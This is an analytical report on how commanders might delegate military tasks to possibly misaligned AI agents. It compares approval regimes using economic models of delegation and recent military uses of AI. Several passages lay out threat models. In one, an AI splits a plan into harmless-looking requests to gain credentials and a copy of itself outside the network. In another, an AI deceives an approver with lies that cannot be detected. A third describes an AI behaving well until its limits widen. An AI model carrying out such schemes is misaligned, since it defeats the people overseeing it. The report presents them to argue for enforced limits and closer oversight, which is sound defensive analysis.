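- **Enforced limits.** They could check that separate software really blocks forbidden commands, which is easier than predicting whether the AI will attempt them.
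- **Variation between runs.** They could repeat the same mission many times and measure how far the results differ, as AISI did with its 25 replays at each level.

Of these, the test of enforced limits depends least on the agent's good faith, because it checks the barrier rather than the agent's restraint. A model that recognises that it is being tested can distort the results of the other three.

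Richard and colleagues identify human supervision as a problem but do not assess it, because that would require experiments on operators as well as machines. They also expect some evidence to emerge only once an agent is in service. They would field the agent in stages, monitor its behaviour and watch for drift in its goals, so that the decision to use it stays under review. If the agent had to work out of contact with its operators, much of that evidence would arrive only after the mission.

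## How much power each form of command gives a misaligned AI

A commander has to choose how to command an AI while he is still unsure of its loyalty. An open mission order gives a misaligned system far more power than order-by-order control does. The gap narrows when the mission order sets limits that the AI cannot change. It also narrows because approving every action protects a commander only if he can judge what he approves, and he may depend on the AI for that.

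### Six factors and one supply road

The power an order gives an AI depends on which actions the AI may take without asking, what forces and access the commander assigns to it, and how long it works between reviews. If it may sub-delegate, it can also add to its own workforce. How well the commander can catch and repair problems depends on what he can see without the AI's help and whether he can reverse what it has done.

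Suppose the colonel gives the AI on the supply road 40 drones for 72 hours. Under order-by-order control, the AI proposes a flight for each drone every half-hour, and an officer approves each one. Under bounded intent, the colonel states his intent, adds control measures enforced by separate software, and reviews the work every six hours. Under open intent, he states the purpose and end state, and expects a report at the end. The figures in the table are assumptions chosen for the comparison.

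| Factor | Order-by-order control | Bounded intent | Open intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | The flights an officer has approved | Any flight within 2 km of the road, but no use of force without approval | Anything that serves the intent |
| Forces and access | 40 drones | 40 drones and the convoy schedule | 40 drones, the schedule and whatever else it can obtain |
| Time between reviews | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 72 hours |
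| Sub-delegation | None | Up to four agents, with credentials from headquarters | As many agents as it finds useful |
| Visibility to the commander | Every request, with the AI's reasons | Reports, fuel records and a camera outside the AI's control | The AI's final report |
| Reversibility | An officer can refuse the next flight | Headquarters can revoke all access | Poor if copies or credentials have spread |

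Multiplying the number of drones by the hours between reviews gives a rough measure of how much the AI could misuse before anyone looked. The result is 20 drone-hours under order-by-order control, 240 under bounded intent and 2,880 under open intent. A commander can also offset a longer gap between reviews by assigning fewer drones. Two drones left unreviewed for the full 72 hours amount to 144 drone-hours, less than the 240 for 40 drones reviewed every six hours.

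Drone-hours don't measure the most dangerous difference between the columns, which is whether the AI can obtain credentials and create agents. The number of drones stays at forty, but an AI with these two permissions can increase its other powers. It could extend its own access past hour 72, alter the records the colonel relies on, or leave copies of itself where he cannot recall them. Most of the extra danger of open intent comes from these permissions, and a commander can withhold both while still letting the AI decide where to fly.

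Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion from decision theory in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, which examines when a person should delegate decisions to an agent whose beliefs and values may differ from their own. Someone willing to delegate every possible decision needs an agent whose preferences match theirs almost perfectly, but someone who delegates only certain kinds of decision can tolerate considerable misalignment if the agent is accurate enough or can do things they cannot. The proof assumes that both parties are perfectly rational, and Herrmann and colleagues expect the problem to be harder with real AI systems, whose aims are opaque. Open intent is close to delegating every possible decision, since nobody can list in advance the decisions the AI will face.

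### When delegation pays

Economists have studied the same choice in companies for about fifty years. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) traces the subject to Bengt Holmström, who described a superior choosing a set of permitted decisions and a better-informed subordinate picking the one he prefers. In a typical case, a division manager knows which investments make sense but always wants to spend more than the owners would, so many firms let managers approve projects only up to a certain size. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) showed that when the two parties' preferences are close enough, the best permitted set is an unbroken range. A boundary on a map or a ceiling on fuel sets such a range.

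Holmström also noticed that delegating a decision is equivalent to asking the subordinate for information and promising to act on it in a particular way. If the colonel's staff approve every flight the AI requests within 2 km of the road, they have delegated the decision to make those flights, even though an officer signs for each one.

Delegation is worthwhile when the subordinate's knowledge does more good than its bias does harm. Herrmann and colleagues give an example in which Alice must decide whether to open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. If she always opens it, she averages 2. Bob knows one of the values that is not in the box. If he wanted what Alice wants, he would average 2.33 for her, so she should let him decide. But Bob overvalues opening the box by 4 half the time and undervalues it by 3 the other half, so he averages only 1.92 for her, and she should decide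 for herself even though he knows more.

Alice could also ask Bob for advice. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) finds that a superior does better to delegate than to consult the subordinate, as long as their conflict is not too large compared with the superior's uncertainty. A biased adviser shades his advice and the superior has to discount it, so information is lost. Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually makes the superior worse off unless the conflict is extreme. This is an argument against order-by-order control of an ordinary subordinate with somewhat different priorities, but it may not apply to a misaligned AI, whose conflict with its superior might be extreme.

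Even a superior with a veto may have little control. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, the superior learns enough to judge a proposal with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. An informed superior picks what she wants. An uninformed one approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, for fear of choosing something worse. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, which rises when the superior is overloaded or the decision is urgent.

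On the supply road, 40 drones with a new flight every half-hour produce 80 requests an hour, or one every 45 seconds, and 5,760 over the mission. Suppose the officer on duty can check eight an hour against a source other than the AI. If the AI is always well informed, it has real authority over the other 72, or 90% of the flights. Order-by-order control then leaves the AI with most of the decisions that bounded intent would have given it openly. If the same tired officer also approves requests for credentials and further agents, the AI has more power than it would under bounded intent.

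In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed superior is right to approve what her subordinate proposes, because the subordinate's favourite project always benefits her somewhat. Aghion and Tirole mention in a footnote that a subordinate might sometimes be able to impose very bad decisions, and that the superior should then keep the formal right to decide. But that right does little good if she still approves proposals she cannot check.

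They also describe "contingent delegation", in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the superior reviews the results. Stopping an activity already under way has its own drawbacks, so she does it only when letting the activity continue would be worse. Bounded intent with reviews every six hours works this way, but only for actions she can still stop.

One of the main reasons for delegating to people probably matters less for machines. People put less effort into finding good projects when they expect a superior to overrule them, as the Prussian regent feared in 1858. An AI agent may search just as hard however often it is overruled. If so, the case for giving it latitude depends more on its speed and knowledge than on its morale.

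### A worked comparison

A small model can put these harms and benefits on one scale. It is an illustration made for this report, but it uses the usual assumptions of these papers. Let the right action be a number *θ* that is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, such as the share of the drones that should watch the northern half of the road. The AI knows *θ*, but the colonel does not. Whether the AI or the colonel chooses the action *a*, the loss is (*a* − *θ*)², so large errors cause much more loss than small ones.

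If the colonel gives the order himself, his best choice is always 1/2, which costs 1/12, or 8/96, on average. With open intent, the AI may choose any number from 0 to 1. With bounded intent, it must stay between 1/4 and 3/4. A loyal AI then errs only when the right action lies outside that band, which costs

2 ∫₀^(1/4) (1/4 − *θ*)² d*θ* = 1/96.

A hostile AI, which wants the colonel to fail, picks whichever end of the band is farther from the right action. This costs

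2 ∫_(1/2)^1 (*θ* − 1/4)² d*θ* = 26/96.

The table gives the average loss in 96ths for four kinds of subordinate.

| Subordinate | Colonel orders 1/2 | Bounded intent | Open intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Ambitious: always wants 1/4 more than is right | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| Indifferent: always wants 1, whatever is right | 8 | 14 | 32 |
| Hostile: wants the worst result | 8 | 26 | 56 |

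The ambitious subordinate is like a general who always attacks a little too far. Even with open intent, he gets better results than blind orders would, which may be one reason armies have tolerated such generals. The indifferent and hostile AIs get much worse results.

If the AI is hostile with probability *h* and otherwise loyal, the expected losses, in 96ths, are 8 for blind orders, (1 − *h*) + 26*h* = 1 + 25*h* for bounded intent, and 56*h* for open intent. Bounded intent beats open intent when *h* is above 1/31, or about 3%, and beats blind orders when *h* is below 7/25, or 28%. If the AI may be indifferent instead of hostile, bounded intent is best when the chance of indifference is between about 5% and 54%.

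The colonel could also adjust the width of the band. The best band runs from about 0.08 to 0.92 if the chance of hostility is 1%, from 1/4 to 3/4 at 11%, and from 0.39 to 0.61 at 30%. He should allow no latitude only when the chance reaches 50%. A hostile AI uses only the two ends of the band, so permitting the actions in between adds no risk and helps if the AI is loyal.

The numbers depend heavily on how little the colonel knows. If his own scouts can tell him whether *θ* is above or below 1/2, he orders 3/4 or 1/4 accordingly, and his average loss falls from 8/96 to 2/96. In that case, bounded intent is best only if the chance of hostility is between about 3% and 4%. A commander with good independent information has much less reason to delegate to an AI he does not trust, at least when he has time to use that information.

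The model leaves out several dangers, and most of them are reasons for tighter limits. No single error in it can cause a loss greater than 1, whereas an AI that copied itself into other networks could do permanent harm. If a hostile AI with open intent caused an extra loss of 10, open intent would be the best choice only if the chance of hostility were below 0.1%, rather than 3%. If it could do the same damage inside the band, bounded intent would beat blind orders only below about 0.7%. The colonel would then need to remove the dangerous actions from the band, because narrowing it would not be enough. The model also covers only one AI on one road. If a thousand roads had identical copies, the average loss on each would be the same, but they could all fail at once.

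The hostile AI in the model also does as much harm as it can immediately, while a real one could behave well until the colonel widened the band. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) cites work by Chen and colleagues on a possible solution, mixing tests with real tasks without telling the AI which is which. If the AI remembers little of what it has done and there are enough tests, a misaligned one either reveals itself or behaves well to avoid detection. An agent that keeps a memory throughout its mission is harder to test this way.

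Finally, the colonel in the model knows how likely each situation is. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and looks for the rule with the smallest worst-case loss. Its subordinate always wants to go further than the superior by a fixed amount. If the superior must announce one fixed set of permitted actions, full delegation is optimal when this bias is at most half the range, and no delegation is optimal when it is larger. She can do better by varying the limits at random. When the bias is exactly half the range, the best fixed rule has a worst-case loss of 1/4. If she orders 1/4 with probability one-third, and otherwise lets the subordinate choose any action from 1/2 to 1, the worst-case loss falls to 3/16.

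Their best rule always offers one low default action, forbids everything just above it, and often permits a range of larger departures with randomly set limits. The gap stops the subordinate from edging upward whenever it wants a little more. On the road, the AI could keep to the normal schedule or make a major change, but it could not keep adding a few drones. However, random limits would make it harder for other units to plan around the AI. The guarantee also covers a subordinate that is biased in a known direction, not a hostile one.

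### What approval can miss

The American air campaign against Iran in 2026 shows how many decisions a modern force may ask people to approve. Lacey, who cites the campaign in a forecast of AI-run wars, writes that AI made it possible to carry out over 13,000 strikes in 38 days. The official count is of targets rather than strikes. *Epic Fury quelled for now, objectives accomplished, U.S. forces remain ready* (Lopez, 2026) reports that General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the force struck more than 13,000 targets in that time, or about one every 4.2 minutes. The pace was higher at first. *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds.

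These averages do not measure how long anyone spent on a decision, because many officers worked at the same time and planners could have studied fixed targets long before the war. If 50 teams had shared the work equally, each would have had about three and a half hours per target. Officers probably had much less time for the 4,000 targets that Caine called dynamic, which appeared when aircraft were already in the air.

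*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, a command program made by Palantir. The program combined radar, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture, identified targets, and suggested which unit and weapon to use against each. After an attack, it could use damage reports to produce a new target list within minutes. Officers supposedly reviewed every target, but Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House worried that approval could become "a mere formality".

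More time would not have prevented every error. On the first day of the war, an American cruise missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed over 170 people, most of them children. A preliminary military assessment found that American maps still did not show that the building, once part of a base, had become a school, and that the site had gone onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials thought human error was the likely cause, and it is unclear whether AI contributed. An officer who had only those maps could have approved the target even with more time to study it.

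Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, argues in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* that people and machines both make mistakes, and that they will make fewer as a team if each checks the other. This is plausible for honest mistakes when the person has another source of information. Checking works less well when both rely on the same faulty map, or when the machine decides what the person sees.

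Fudenberg and Liang show how much damage an AI can do when a human makes every decision. A doctor knows that 40% of patients need a risky treatment, but not which ones. Treating a patient who needs it scores 1, and treating one who does not scores −1. Without further information, the doctor does best to treat nobody, for an average score of 0. The doctor lets an AI use a patient attribute that divides people into groups of 40% and 60%. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, and an honest AI raises the average score to 0.4. A hostile AI instead reports that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. That is also 40% of all patients, so the doctor cannot detect the lie. The doctor treats the larger group, none of whom need it, and the average score falls to −0.6.

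The worked comparison gives a similar result. Suppose the colonel gives every order himself, but learns from the AI instead of his scouts whether *θ* is above or below 1/2, and believes what it reports. His average loss is 2/96 if the AI is loyal and 26/96 if it is hostile. Under bounded intent, his average loss is 1/96 with a loyal AI and 26/96 with a hostile one. In this case, order-by-order control gives a hostile AI as much power to do harm as bounded intent does, and the colonel benefits less from a loyal one.

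Fudenberg and Liang propose limiting how many decisions the AI can influence. If only 25% of patients need treatment, and the AI may use only an attribute that separates 1% of patients from the rest, it can cause at most 1% of patients to be treated wrongly. A colonel could likewise let the AI advise on one stretch of the road while his staff plan the rest from other sources.

A misaligned AI could also divide a harmful plan into requests that look harmless. On Monday morning, it asks to station a relay drone on the ridge to improve reception. In the afternoon, it asks a different officer for permission to keep a backup of the convoy schedule on the field hospital's server. The night shift lets it include its own planning software in the backup, so the schedule will still work after a failure. The next day, someone grants it a maintenance account to test the backup. Each request is sensible,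 but together they give the AI a working copy of itself outside the road's network, with an account and a radio link. An officer who reviews only the next action would miss this, but another could catch it by regularly listing everything the AI has gained since the start. Software that blocks new copies and credentials would stop the plan even if nobody recognised it.

Order-by-order control also fails under jamming. An AI that loses its link must either stop or act on authority it received earlier, and acting on earlier authority is already a form of mission command. A busy headquarters is also easy to find by its electronic emissions. American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures* describes a satellite image in which a training brigade's command posts stand out by their emissions, and notes that Russia has lost many static headquarters in Ukraine to precision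 fire. Eighty requests an hour, each with a reply, would add to those emissions.

### The argument from speed

Lacey's claim that the side with humans in or on the loop will lose is the strongest challenge to order-by-order control, and in some settings he is probably right. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* makes the narrower argument that in cyber operations a human review step is sometimes "the step that ensures we lose". Drone swarms are another likely case. According to *Beyond Linear Planning* (Liikola and Blomvall, 2025), drones in a swarm can coordinate without central control and so respond faster than traditional systems. Requiring a person to approve each manoeuvre would remove that advantage.

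But this argument only counts against waiting for approval. Software can check a drone's position against a boundary in far less time than the drone takes to turn, so bounded intent can be nearly as fast as open intent. Limits slow the AI only when it reaches one and has to request approval, and the commander can choose limits that an honest AI would seldom reach.

Lacey's scenario includes some limits. His agents act within the intent and their assigned authority, and higher-level agents can overrule them. He expects the intent to run to tens of thousands of pages and to include any moral restraint the commander wants, because the AI will pursue the intent "ruthlessly" and supply no restraint itself. An intent that long resembles a set of detailed orders more than the brief paragraph the U.S. Army asks for. The overseers are all AI agents too, possibly copies of the agents they oversee.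 He also expects the systems to reprogram themselves during the fighting, so by the end of the first day a system that nobody had tested would be carrying out the colonel's intent.

Speed also has to serve a purpose. Defense One (2026) describes using tools like Maven as putting tactics before strategy, with no "causal mechanism" connecting the targets to the war's aims. Lacey partly agrees, since he thinks that humans must still make the decision to start a war, and that the loser of the opening battle may fight on.

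Some evidence favours keeping people involved in planning. A CSIS study led by the researcher who wrote the American University article compared ways of building AI agents into a military staff for a blockade, a missile campaign and an island landing. In all three scenarios, the best design had humans refine options that the agents produced continuously. The study tested only planning, so it does not show what would happen in a fight that lasted seconds.

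Lacey's comparison between a slow human and a fast AI assumes that the AI is loyal. Suppose a loyal AI would win the opening battle 70% of the time, and a force that waited for human decisions would win 40%. If a disloyal AI would merely lose the battle, the commander should choose the AI as long as the chance of disloyalty is below 43%. But a disloyal AI might instead use the force for its own ends. If winning is worth 1, losing 0 and this outcome −10, the commander should choose the AI only if the chance of disloyalty is below 2.8%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the commander cannot decide on the basis of speed without also estimating the chance of disloyalty.

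A misaligned AI could also make the argument itself. *Strong Artificial Intelligence* includes a fictional scenario in which an American AI urges the country's leaders to give it access to all defence systems, insisting that nothing else can stop a Chinese AI. They agree, and the Chinese system responds within 12 hours. Leaders who already believed that any human delay meant defeat would find it hard to refuse this request, and they would probably rely on the same AI to judge how dangerous the rival was.

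### An AI at the centre

Keeping decisions at the top of the chain of command is a safeguard against a misaligned subordinate, but it makes matters worse if the misaligned system is at the top.

Nichols writes that China's military is centralising and "testing whether AI can replace commanders its leader no longer trusts". He does not elaborate, so the claim remains unconfirmed. The motive is believable, since a ruler who fears disloyal generals may prefer a machine that seems to have no ambitions. But the ruler would be replacing many people who have different aims with one system, or many copies of it, whose aims he could not check.

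The United States has centralised its information more than its decisions. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that all American combatant commands use Maven, that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems, and that the Pentagon also uses it for logistics, readiness, supply chains and budget data. Maven commands no one, so it has no formal authority in Aghion and Tirole's terms, but a system that prepares the picture, the options and the damage reports for every headquarters could acquire a good deal of real authority. The separate systems were inefficient, but an officer could compare them.

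An AI in the colonel's place would hold more power on nearly every factor than the AI on the road does under bounded intent. It would direct the whole force, delegate to every unit in it, and write the reports that went to the generals. Strict obedience among its subordinates would help it, because a captain who may not move a platoon without permission is also unlikely to question an order to hand her fuel to an unfamiliar unit. A captain trained in mission command would ask what the order was for, check whether it fit what she could see, and call the neighbouring battalion if it did not. A force that puts AI in its headquarters therefore has a reason to give the people under it more latitude.
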